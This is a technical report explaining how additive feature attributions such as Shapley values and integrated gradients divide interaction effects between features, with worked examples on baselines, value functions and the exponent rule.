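# How per-feature attributions split and hide interactions between features

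## Feature attributions, baselines and interactions

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature (an applicant's income, a pixel in a scan, a word in a review) a single number for how much it contributed to the output. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of a model that decides on loans, where the scores show how influential each feature was for one applicant. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that developers can use the scores to debug a network, and that a doctor can use them to see which part of an image led a network to its diagnosis.

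For a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, feature $i$ can be given the score $\beta_i x_i$. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this implicitly measures the feature's contribution compared with $x_i = 0$, and zero may be an arbitrary point on the scale. Deep networks and large tree ensembles don't have one coefficient per feature, so their scores have to come from the model's behaviour on different inputs.

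The most widely used methods produce additive scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the SHAP family of methods, define the class through a small linear model that stands in for the real one:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if absent, $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, and $\phi_0$ is the reference value, the output with no feature present. Lundberg and Lee also require $g$ to equal the real prediction when every feature is present. The scores then sum to the prediction minus the reference value, a property called completeness.

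Completeness gives the scores the same unit as the model's output. If a model prices insurance in dollars and one feature scores 40, that feature accounts for $40 of the difference between this customer's premium and the reference premium. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, not just to pick the top label.

### The baseline and the value function

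People usually assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. Attribution methods make a similar comparison using a baseline, a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of features. For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image.

Attributions depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Chen and colleagues use an all-zeros baseline to explain a linear model's prediction for one man from his height, weight and gender. His gender scores 0 if male is coded as 0 but −10 if male is coded as 1, even though the model's coefficients change to match the coding and its predictions stay the same. A single baseline also can't attribute anything to a feature whose value matches it, so the black pixels of an image always score zero against a black baseline.

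Scoring features one at a time requires the model's output when only some of them are present. Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is the set of features kept at their actual values, and $\bar{S}$ is the rest. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output, or expected output, when only the features in $S$ take their actual values. Most models can't run with missing inputs, so the features in $\bar{S}$ need substitute values, and there are three common ways to choose them.

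The simplest takes the absent values from a fixed baseline input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})$$

The interventional value function averages over the data instead. It draws the absent features from their joint distribution and ignores the values of the features kept:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

This equals the fixed-baseline version averaged over many baselines, one for each row of data. The conditional value function draws the absent features only from cases that agree with the features kept:

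$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Suppose a model takes weight and body mass index, and $S$ contains only weight. The conditional version averages over index values plausible for a person of that weight. The interventional version averages over everyone's index values, so it may pair a very heavy person with a very low index.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a model with three features where the third is always the product of the other two. Interventional averaging almost always breaks this rule, so it gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. Conditional averaging avoids this problem but is hard to estimate. In an example from Chen and colleagues, hardly anyone in a dataset is exactly 5.879 feet tall, so the average may be based on only a few people,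 or one.

The names vary confusingly between papers. Chen and colleagues use "marginal" for what this report calls interventional, and Sundararajan and Najmi use "random baseline". *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" differently, for a draw that follows the causal structure of the data. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then approximated these by assuming that features are independent. Their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, therefore estimates the interventional quantity, as Kumar and colleagues note.

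### The Shapley value

Completeness alone leaves the individual scores open, since it is one equation with $d$ unknowns. The best-known way of settling them comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how a group should share what its members earn together. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's marginal contribution to a given group is the profit with that employee minus the profit without. The amount usually depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it:

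$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ that leaves out feature $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The sum is therefore the average change in $v$ when $i$ is added, taken over all orders of adding the features one by one. With three features, adding $i$ to the empty set has weight 1/3, adding it to each of the other features alone has weight 1/6, and adding it to both has weight 1/3 (Herren and Hahn 2022, *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*).

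Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies four axioms for every $v$:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, which is completeness under its older name.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every set containing neither get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature whose marginal contribution is always zero scores zero.
- Additivity: the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores for each.

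The theorem takes $v$ as given and doesn't help anyone choose it. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the three value functions can give three different sets of scores for the same prediction, each of them the unique Shapley values for its own $v$. They conclude that the uniqueness result loses its meaning for model explanation. That seems too strong, since the result still holds once $v$ is fixed, but the axioms can't settle a dispute about baselines.

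*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "That conclusion goes too far, since the theorem still holds once $v$ is fixed, but the axioms can't settle a dispute about baselines."*

The other difficulty is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ sets of features, which is over a million sets when $d = 20$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 features, and models with more features need sampling or shortcuts.

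### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, works on models that have gradients, such as neural networks, and uses a fixed baseline input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ marks a position on the straight line from the baseline $x'$ (at $\alpha = 0$) to the input $x$ (at $\alpha = 1$). The derivative is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ at that position, so the integral is the average slope along the line. The feature's score is this average multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$, the feature's change from baseline to input.

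The slope at the input can miss a feature's effect. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a one-feature function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a plain gradient gives the feature no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1. The integrated gradient is the average slope along the line from 0 to 2, which is 1/2, times the distance of 2, which gives 1. Completeness holds in general because integrating the slope along the line gives the total change in $f$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

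With the same fixed baseline, the two methods use different inputs. The Shapley value uses only hybrids in which each feature is either at its baseline or at its actual value. Integrated gradients moves all the features together from their baselines to their actual values, so it uses none of those hybrids except the two endpoints.

### What an interaction is

Take a model with two features, A and B. Suppose $v$ is 0 with neither feature, 2 with A alone, 3 with B alone, and 9 with both. The function $2a + 3b + 4ab$ behaves like this when $a$ and $b$ go from 0 to 1. The main effect of A is 2 and the main effect of B is 3. Together they explain 5 of the 9. The other 4 appears only when both features are present, and it is the pure interaction term of the pair:

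$$9 - 2 - 3 + 0 = 4$$

For larger groups the same subtraction has to go through every subgroup. The general formula is an inclusion-exclusion sum, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) use in *Distributing Synergy Functions* to define interactions:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

The sum runs over all subsets $T$ of the group $S$, including the empty set and $S$ itself, with alternating signs. For three features it starts from the value with all three, subtracts the three pairs, adds back the three single features, and subtracts the value with none. Other authors call $m(S)$ a Harsanyi dividend, a Möbius coefficient or a synergy. Adding the terms back up returns the original function:

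$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T)$$

So the full set of $2^d$ terms holds exactly the information in $v$, sorted by which group produces it.

An interaction term can be negative. If either of two alarms alone raises the output from 0 to 1, each has a main effect of 1, and their interaction is −1 because the second alarm adds nothing.

The size of an interaction term also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the product $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1) to show how attributions shift with the baseline, and the same example works for interactions. From a baseline of (0, 0), changing either feature alone has no effect, but changing both raises the output from 0 to 1, so the interaction term is 1. From a baseline of (1, 0), only the second feature changes and it produces the whole change in output, so the term is 0 even though the model still multiplies the two features.

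### Interaction and correlation

Two features interact in a model when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. They are correlated when they tend to take related values in the data. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model that multiplies the results of two independent coin flips has an interaction between them, although the flips are uncorrelated.

The opposite case is where people go wrong, because a value function can turn correlation into an apparent interaction. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a model that returns its first feature and ignores the second, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are always equal. At the input (1, 1), their value functions and the interaction terms that follow from them are:

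| Features kept | Conditional $v$ | Interventional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| first only | 1 | 1 |
| second only | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| pure interaction term | −1/2 | 0 |

Under the conditional version, learning the second feature reveals the first, so $v$ rises to 1 even though the model never uses the second feature. The interaction term is −1/2 because the two features carry the same information, and each has a Shapley value of 1/4. Under the interventional version, the interaction term is 0, and the Shapley values are 1/2 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

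This also happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The fitted model ignored seven of its ten features, but conditional Shapley values still gave those seven non-zero scores. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the conditional version is the wrong way to drop a feature. Chen and colleagues are less critical, since someone checking whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through its correlates may want credit to spread this way. The disagreement is partly about what "relevant" means. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes several senses, including association with an outcome, change in a fitted prediction function, and causal effect. Change in the prediction function is the sense that matters for finding interactions inside a model, and the conditional value function measures it poorly.

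The interventional version isn't wholly free of correlation either. If a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, its interaction terms are all zero however correlated the data are. But for the product $x_1 x_2$ the term works out as

$$(x_1 - \mu_1)(x_2 - \mu_2) + \mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the features' averages and the last part is their covariance. The data can change the size of an interaction that the model has. A fixed baseline input removes this dependence.

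### Three effects and two scores

In the example with A and B, the prediction of 9 is made up of 2 from A, 3 from B and 4 from the pair. An additive attribution has the form $\phi_0 + \phi_A z_A + \phi_B z_B$, which has no term for the pair. Sundararajan and Najmi describe attributions as "a kind of forced linearization of the function" for this reason. If $\phi_A$ is 2 and $\phi_B$ is 3, the scores match what each feature does alone, but they sum to 5 and miss the prediction by 4. Completeness requires the scores to sum to 9, so the 4 from the pair has to be included in the scores for A and B.

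Assigning all of the 4 to A gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 3. Assigning it all to B gives 2 and 7, and the Shapley value splits it equally, giving 4 and 5. All three pairs are complete. The 4 belongs to neither feature, since neither produces any of it alone, but an additive attribution has to include it in A's score, B's score or both.

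## How Shapley values divide an interaction

A value function that consists of a single pure interaction among a group of $k$ features equals $m$ for any set that contains the whole group and 0 for any other set. If the features enter one at a time in some order, the value stays at 0 until the last member of the group enters, then jumps to $m$ and stays there. In that order, the last member's marginal contribution is $m$ and every other feature's is 0.

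The Shapley value averages over all orders, and each of the $k$ members is the last of the group to enter in $1/k$ of them. Each member therefore scores $m/k$, and features outside the group score 0. Suppose the output is 12 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise. Each feature comes last in two of the six orders, so each scores (2 × 12)/6 = 4.

Most value functions contain many interaction terms at once. But any $v$ is the sum of its terms, and each term switches on when its group is complete, so each one taken alone is a value function of this simple kind. By the additivity axiom, a feature's score for the sum is the sum of its scores for the terms:

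$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

The sum runs over every group $T$ that contains feature $i$. Feature $i$ receives all of its main effect, half of the interaction term for each pair it belongs to, a third of the term for each triple, and so on.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit this formula to Harsanyi's *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963), the source of the name "Harsanyi dividend". Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, instead cite Shapley's original 1953 paper, and they recommend the formula to newcomers as more intuitive than the usual definition. The formula also shows what happens to each interaction, which the average over orders hides.

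Herren and Hahn work out the three-feature case from the usual definition. Writing each marginal contribution of feature 1 in terms of main effects and interactions, with the weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13 m_1 + \tfrac16 (m_1 + m_{12}) + \tfrac16 (m_1 + m_{13}) + \tfrac13 (m_1 + m_{12} + m_{13} + m_{123})$$

which simplifies to

$$\phi_1 = m_1 + \tfrac12 (m_{12} + m_{13}) + \tfrac13 m_{123}$$

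Feature 1's marginal contribution includes $m_{12}$ whenever feature 2 is already present, which has a total weight of 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. It includes the triple's term only when feature 1 enters last, which has a weight of 1/3.

The equal split can define the Shapley value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restate an older theorem that the Shapley value is the only linear attribution that divides every pure interaction equally among its members.

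Both methods give the same answer for features A and B, where $v$ is 0 with neither, 2 with A alone, 3 with B alone and 9 with both. If A enters first, it adds 2 and B then adds 7. If B enters first, it adds 3 and A then adds 6. The averages are 4 for A and 5 for B. By the formula, A gets 2 + 4/2 = 4 and B gets 3 + 4/2 = 5. The game theorist Sergiu Hart describes the two-player rule as one that "divides the surplus equally", where the surplus is what the pair earns together beyond the sum of what each earns alone.

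Feature A's marginal contribution is 2 in one order and 6 in the other. Its Shapley value is the average, 4, which A doesn't contribute in either order. Shapley residuals measure this kind of gap between a feature's score and its marginal contributions.

Negative interaction terms split the same way. With the two alarms, each keeps its main effect of 1 and takes half of the −1 interaction, so each scores 1/2. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, each feature has a main effect of 1/2 and takes half of the −1/2 interaction, which gives the conditional scores of 1/4. Enouen and Liu call an interaction redundant when it comes from shared information and synergistic when features do more together than apart. The formula divides both kinds equally among the features involved, and Enouen and Liu expect the two kinds to become hard to separate in real data with many higher-order interactions.

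### Products of features

Kumar and colleagues apply the Shapley value to a model that multiplies $d$ features together. The features are independent and each averages zero over the data. Independence makes the conditional and interventional value functions the same, and both factor into a part for the features kept and a part for the rest:

$$v(S) = \Big(\prod_{j \in S} x_j\Big)\Big(\prod_{j \notin S} \mathbb{E}[X_j]\Big)$$

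Every absent feature contributes a factor of zero, so $v(S)$ is zero unless $S$ contains all the features. The whole prediction is then one pure interaction of $d$ features, and each feature's Shapley value is $f(x)/d$.

The individual values $x_i$ don't affect how the product is divided. At the input (10, 0.5, 2) the product is 10, and all three features score 10/3. But in a linear model with independent features, feature $i$ scores $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, so values further from the average get scores further from zero.

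Kumar and colleagues argue that such scores are uninformative for anyone who wants to know which input change would move the prediction most. In this example, raising the first feature by one unit, from 10 to 11, increases the output from 10 to 11, while raising the second by one unit, from 0.5 to 1.5, increases it from 10 to 30.

But equal scores do reflect other senses in which the product's three features are equally important. Setting any one of them to its average of zero makes the output zero, and raising any one by 10% raises the output by 10%.

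The result also needs averages of exactly zero. If two independent features have averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the first one's Shapley value for the product is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12 (x_1 - \mu_1)(x_2 + \mu_2)$$

and the second's has the same form with the features swapped. The distance from the average now matters again, because part of the product has become main effects. Zero averages aren't exotic, since developers often standardise features before training, which includes subtracting each one's average. Independence is the less realistic of the two assumptions.

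### The baseline decides what counts as interaction

The same thing happens with a fixed baseline input. Suppose a courier's model quotes a price by multiplying weight and distance, $f = x_1 x_2$, and the quote to explain has a weight of 3 and a distance of 2. One could compare it with an empty parcel that goes nowhere, (0, 0), or with a standard parcel, (1, 1):

| | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) |
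|---|---|---|
| $v$ with neither feature | 0 | 1 |
| $v$ with weight only | 0 | 3 |
| $v$ with distance only | 0 | 2 |
| $v$ with both | 6 | 6 |
| main effect of weight | 0 | 2 |
| main effect of distance | 0 | 1 |
| pure interaction term | 6 | 2 |
| Shapley value of weight | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value of distance | 3 | 2 |

With a baseline of (0, 0), the entire quote is interaction, and each feature gets 3. With a baseline of (1, 1), the difference to explain is 5. Main effects account for 3 of it, and the remaining 2 is interaction, which the features split equally, 1 each.

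Weight scores 3 in both columns, so readers can't tell from the score alone that the first 3 comes entirely from interaction, while two thirds of the second is weight's own effect.

The model hasn't changed between the columns, so it may seem odd that the amount of interaction has. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define a pure interaction as a function that varies in all the features of its group and is zero whenever any one of them is at its baseline value. The product $x_1 x_2$ meets this definition for the baseline (0, 0) but not for (1, 1), since a standard weight doesn't make the price zero. Around (1, 1) the product breaks up into

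$$x_1 x_2 = 1 + (x_1 - 1) + (x_2 - 1) + (x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1)$$

and at (3, 2) these four parts are 1, 2, 1 and 2. Only the last one is a pure interaction.

Herren and Hahn show that a feature's score for a set of baselines is the average of its scores for each baseline. If (0, 0) and (1, 1) count equally, the score is 3 for weight and 2.5 for distance. These add up to 5.5, which is the quote of 6 minus the average reference price of 0.5.

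The choice of baseline therefore affects what counts as an interaction, and the reason for that choice has to come from outside the mathematics. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that some models may have no input that represents absence, and that baseline attributions may suit those models badly. For example, it's hard to say what a loan applicant with no age would be, whereas a parcel with no weight at least makes sense.

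### The case for equal shares

The main defence of the equal split is that nothing in $v$ justifies any other. In a pure interaction, removing any member of the group takes the value to zero, and relabelling the members leaves $v$ unchanged, so a rule that gave one member more would have to rely on something other than $v$. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, presents the symmetry axiom as a principle of fairness, under which interchangeable agents should receive equal shares. Shapley's *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) similarly describes the value as an "unbiased measure" of what a player can expect to add to a coalition formed at random.

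For a pure interaction, this defence is sound if $v$ contains all the relevant information. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a case where it seems not to. Their function is $x_1^{100} x_2$ with a baseline of (0, 0), and at the input (2, 2) it equals $2^{101}$. The value function is zero unless both features are present, so each scores $2^{100}$. They find this equal split intuitively wrong because the two features enter the formula very differently. Integrated gradients splits the same amount 100 to 1. But $v$ doesn't include the exponent. It contains the output at only four points, and other functions, such as $2^{99} x_1 x_2$, give the same four values. The objection to the equal split is therefore an objection to using a value function based only on the endpoints.

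Causal knowledge is another kind of information that $v$ can lack. Kumar and colleagues discuss asymmetric Shapley values, a proposal by Frye and colleagues that drops the symmetry axiom and averages over only some orders, for instance those in which causes enter before their effects. In the 0, 2, 3, 9 example, A scores 4 and B scores 5 without causal knowledge. If A is known to be a cause of B, only the order with A first remains, so A scores 2 and B scores 7, and the whole interaction is credited to B. If B is known to be a cause of A, the whole interaction is credited to A, and the scores are 6 and 3. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the scores depend so heavily on how much causal knowledge is used.

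Symmetry also assigns equal shares to individual features, and developers have some choice in what counts as a feature. Suppose a model multiplies length, width and price per square metre, with a baseline of zero for each. Each feature gets a third of the output. If the developer multiplies length by width beforehand to make a single area feature, price gets half, even though the model's predictions are the same.

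Kumar and colleagues find a related problem with duplicated features under the conditional value function. Give the A and B example a third feature C that always equals B, so that knowing either B or C is as good as knowing both. The scores change as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| two features | 4 | 5 | – |
| three features | 4.67 | 2.17 | 2.17 |

B and C together now score 4.33, less than B scored alone, and A has gained the difference. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking feature that matches it perfectly, two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different scores for B. The equal split is therefore fair only relative to the chosen list of features.

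Another defence of Shapley values depends on which question they are meant to answer. Kumar and colleagues note that a set of Shapley values can be read as an answer to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" or, with a fixed baseline, why the model gave this output rather than the baseline's. Under this reading, the scores are shares of that difference. When the courier's quote is 6 instead of 1, weight accounts for 3 of the extra 5 and distance for 2. These shares don't predict the effect of a heavier parcel, but that isn't a flaw, because it is a different question.

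Kumar and colleagues have two reservations about this reading. An average prediction can be a strange thing to compare with, because it may not be the prediction for any actual case. For example, if a model outputs only 0 or 1 and averages 0.3, nobody would expect it to output 0.3. A fixed baseline input avoids this problem. They also doubt that averaging over every possible comparison produces a good explanation, because people tend to prefer some comparisons to others.

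Kumar and colleagues use an example that goes back to the philosopher Peter Lipton. A species of beetle grows longer wings than normal at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. Lipton argues that the temperature is the better explanation, since it is necessary for long wings and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues think this preference fundamentally conflicts with dividing the outcome additively among the three causes.

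The equal split still agrees with Lipton in favoring the temperature when a beetle has both mutations. Let $v$ be 1 when the wings are long and 0 otherwise, and suppose the beetle is at the right temperature. The temperature has an interaction term of 1 with each mutation, and all three together have a term of −1 because the second mutation adds nothing. The temperature scores 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each mutation scores 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. If the beetle has only one mutation, the temperature and that mutation score 1/2 each, although Lipton would still choose the temperature.

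### The additivity axiom

Game theorists have been more suspicious of additivity than of symmetry. In a textbook passage quoted by Kumar and colleagues, Osborne and Rubinstein call additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and the dummy axiom. The complaint is that the sum of two games has little meaning. If a group of people plays one game and then another, it isn't obvious that each person's fair share of the combined earnings should be the sum of their fair shares from each game.

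The sum of two models often has a meaning. All three value functions are linear in $f$, so the value function of a sum of two models is the sum of their value functions. A gradient-boosted ensemble, for example, adds up the outputs of many decision trees, so by additivity a feature's score for the ensemble is the sum of its scores for the trees. Kumar and colleagues accept that the axiom seems reasonable when the models are additive, but they are concerned about models that aren't.

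Kumar and colleagues also note that, without additivity, a rule could satisfy the remaining axioms by giving zero to every dummy feature and dividing the whole difference from the baseline output equally among the others. For $f = 100x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), this rule gives each feature 50.5. This is a bad explanation, and they concede that additivity seems necessary for the scores to be meaningful for an additive model.

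Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, weakens the objection further by showing that the axiom doesn't have to cover sums of unrelated games. It's enough to apply the axioms to the subgames of $v$ and to their sums and differences. A subgame here is the value function that results from leaving some of the features at their baselines throughout. For A and B, two subtractions isolate the interaction:

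| Features present | $v$ | $v$ with B always at baseline | $v$ with A always at baseline | what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| both | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The last column is the pure interaction of A and B. All the games in the table come from the same model and input, so there is no need to imagine adding this model to another.

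Neyman also shows that strong positivity can replace additivity. Under this condition, if a player's marginal contributions are all at least as large in one game as in another, the player's score must be too. The rule that divides everything equally among non-dummies violates this condition. Feature 2 always adds 1 in both $x_1 + x_2$ and $100x_1 + x_2$, but its score rises from 1 to 50.5.

Dividing an interaction in proportion to the features' main effects also violates the requirement that a feature's score depend only on its own marginal contributions. With main effects of 2 for A and 3 for B and an interaction of 4, this rule gives A a total of 3.6 and B a total of 5.4. Now suppose that A alone does nothing, so that $v$ is 0 with A alone, 3 with B alone and 7 with both. B still adds 3 on its own and 7 after A, and the interaction is still 4. But B now has the only main effect, so the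 rule gives it the whole interaction and its score rises to 7. The Shapley value gives B a score of 5 in both cases. The requirement is debatable, but it is much more concrete than the additivity of games.

The equal split of a product doesn't depend on additivity either. A product of independent, zero-centred features is a single pure interaction. Efficiency makes the shares sum to $f(x)$ and symmetry makes them equal, so each of the $d$ features gets $f(x)/d$. Kumar and colleagues present this score as part of their case against additivity, but their own alternative rule, which drops the axiom, gives the same score. A different result would require a different value function, or a method that gives up symmetry or uses the model's output at points that $v$ leaves out.

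## How integrated gradients and other gradient methods divide an interaction

Integrated gradients depends on the model's slope at points between the baseline and the input, so it can divide a pure interaction unequally. The simplest case is a product of powers with a baseline of zero for every feature:

$$f(x) = x_1^{m_1} x_2^{m_2} \cdots x_d^{m_d}$$

Let $M$ be the sum of the exponents. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, each feature has the value $\alpha x_i$. Differentiating with respect to $x_i$ brings down a factor of $m_i$ and lowers that exponent by one, so feature $i$'s change from the baseline times the slope is

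$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = m_i\, \alpha^{M-1} f(x)$$

The average of $\alpha^{M-1}$ between 0 and 1 is $1/M$, which gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \frac{m_i}{M}\, f(x)$$

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive this rule, under which each feature's share is proportional to its exponent.

The function $x_1^2 x_2$ equals 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on the straight path between them, the slope is $2\alpha^2$ for the first feature and $\alpha^2$ for the second. Integrated gradients averages these slopes over the path, which gives scores of 2/3 and 1/3. The Shapley values are both 1/2, because neither feature changes the output alone.

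For $x_1^{100} x_2$, the rule gives $x_1$ 100 times as much credit as $x_2$, as in the previous section. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call this split "much more equitable" than equal shares.

The features' values don't affect the shares. When $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the product $x_1^2 x_2$ is 50, and the scores are 33.3 and 16.7, again a ratio of two to one.

### From powers to other functions

For a baseline other than zero, the rule applies to powers of each feature's distance from its baseline. Suppose $x_1^2 x_2$ goes from (1, 1) to (2, 2), so the output rises from 1 to 8. With $u = x_1 - 1$ and $w = x_2 - 1$, the function is

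$$x_1^2 x_2 = 1 + 2u + u^2 + w + 2uw + u^2w$$

At the input, $u$ and $w$ are both 1. The first feature has a main effect of 3, the second has a main effect of 1, and $2uw$ and $u^2w$ together make up a pure interaction of 3. Integrated gradients splits $2uw$ equally and $u^2w$ two to one in favor of $u$. This gives $u$ a score of 4.67 and $w$ a score of 2.33, compared with Shapley values of 4.5 and 2.5.

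Many functions that aren't polynomials can be written as an infinite sum of such terms, called a Taylor series. A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals its Taylor series around that point. Networks built from smooth parts such as sigmoid and softmax are analytic. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add a continuity condition, which requires the scores for the partial sums of a Taylor series to approach the scores for the whole function as more terms are included. They prove that integrated gradients is the only attribution method on analytic functions that is linear, meets this condition and follows the exponent rule. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) contains the same characterization, among others.

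The argument assumes that the series around the baseline converges all the way to the input, which isn't true of every analytic function. The series for the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$ around zero converges only for $z$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Integrated gradients is still well defined outside that range, but summing the series doesn't give its scores there.

ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, is a harder case because it has a kink at zero. For example, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ outputs 1 at (1, 1), but its output is flat at 0 around the baseline of (0, 0), so every term of the Taylor series there is 0. Integrated gradients still works. Along the line from the baseline to (1, 1), the output stays at 0 for the first two thirds, and over the last third the slopes are 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The scores are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, in proportion to the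 neuron's weights, while the Shapley values are again 1/2 and 1/2.

The usual remedy is to replace ReLU with softplus, $\ln(1+e^{kz})/k$, a smooth function that approaches ReLU as $k$ grows. But as $k$ grows, the range over which softplus's Taylor series converges shrinks. For ReLU networks, the exponent rule is more useful for understanding integrated gradients than for calculating scores.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that integrated gradients isn't defined for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the function has a kink where the two features are equal, and they are equal along the whole line. Writing the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ and replacing the ReLU with softplus gives each feature 1/2. At (1, 0.99), however, the first feature is larger all along the line, so it scores 1 and the second scores 0. Changing one input by 0.01 therefore moves half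 the credit, while the Shapley values only change from 1/2 each to 0.505 and 0.495.

Software may still produce an answer at (1, 1), because deep-learning libraries usually set the slope of ReLU at its kink to 0. With the formula above, the second feature then gets all the attribution. Swapping the two features in the formula leaves the function unchanged but gives all the attribution to the first.

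### Where the two methods agree

The exponent rule gives equal shares when all the exponents are 1, so for a plain product the two methods agree. A result from game theory explains why and extends the agreement to a whole class of models. In 1972 Guillermo Owen introduced the multilinear extension of a game, which turns $v$ into a smooth function of $d$ probabilities:

$$\tilde v(p) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{j \in S} p_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - p_j)$$

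This is the expected value of $v$ when each feature $j$ is independently present with probability $p_j$. Owen proved that the Shapley value is the average slope of this function along the diagonal, where all the probabilities are equal:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \tilde v}{\partial p_i}(t, t, \dots, t)\, dt$$

*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) writes out the slope as

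$$\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} t^{|S|}(1-t)^{d-1-|S|}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

which is feature $i$'s expected marginal contribution when each other feature is present with probability $t$. Integrating $t^{|S|}(1-t)^{d-1-|S|}$ from 0 to 1 gives $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!/d!$, the weight in the Shapley formula. One can picture the features arriving at independent random times between 0 and 1. When feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, each of the others has already arrived with probability $t$, and all orders of arrival are equally likely.

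Owen's integral has the same form as integrated gradients but uses a different function, $\tilde v$. Halfway along its path, integrated gradients evaluates the model with every feature midway between its baseline and its actual value. At the midpoint of Owen's diagonal, $\tilde v$ is the model's average output when a separate coin flip sets each feature to either its baseline or its actual value. For example, if $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1, the function $x_1^2$ is 1/4 at the midpoint, but its coin-flip average is 1/2.

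If the model is linear in each feature separately, as $x_1 x_2$ is, its output with a feature halfway between its baseline and actual values is the average of the outputs at those two values. When each feature is rescaled to run from 0 at its baseline to 1 at its actual value, the model is multilinear and equals $v$ at every on/off combination. *Faith-Shap* (2022) and *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) both note that a value function has only one multilinear extension, so the model must be the extension of $v$, and the two integrals are the same.

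For example, the function $2a + 3b + 4ab$ has slopes of $2 + 4t$ in $a$ and $3 + 4t$ in $b$ at the point $(t, t)$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, these slopes average 4 and 5, which are the Shapley values of A and B.

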